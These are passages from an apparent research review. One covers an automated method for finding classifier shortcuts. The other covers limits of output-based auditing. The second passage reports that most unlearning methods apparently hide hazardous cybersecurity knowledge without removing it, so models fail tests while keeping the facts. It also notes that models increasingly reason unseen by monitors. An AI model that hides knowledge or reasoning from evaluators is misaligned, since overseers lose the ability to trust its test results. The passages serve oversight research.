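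*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a test that a program can run. The program keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier's probability for that label falls. On MNLI, the method rediscovered the shortcuts based on word overlap and negation, and confirmed that BERT used 9 of the 10 patterns tested and RoBERTa used 6. It doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcuts in advance, but it can find only patterns that occur in the training examples the language model reads.

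Even a very good search of a model's outputs could miss some faults. Shone and Dunlap tested models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model can fail every question about the subject and still contain the facts. Current models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey therefore expects that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).
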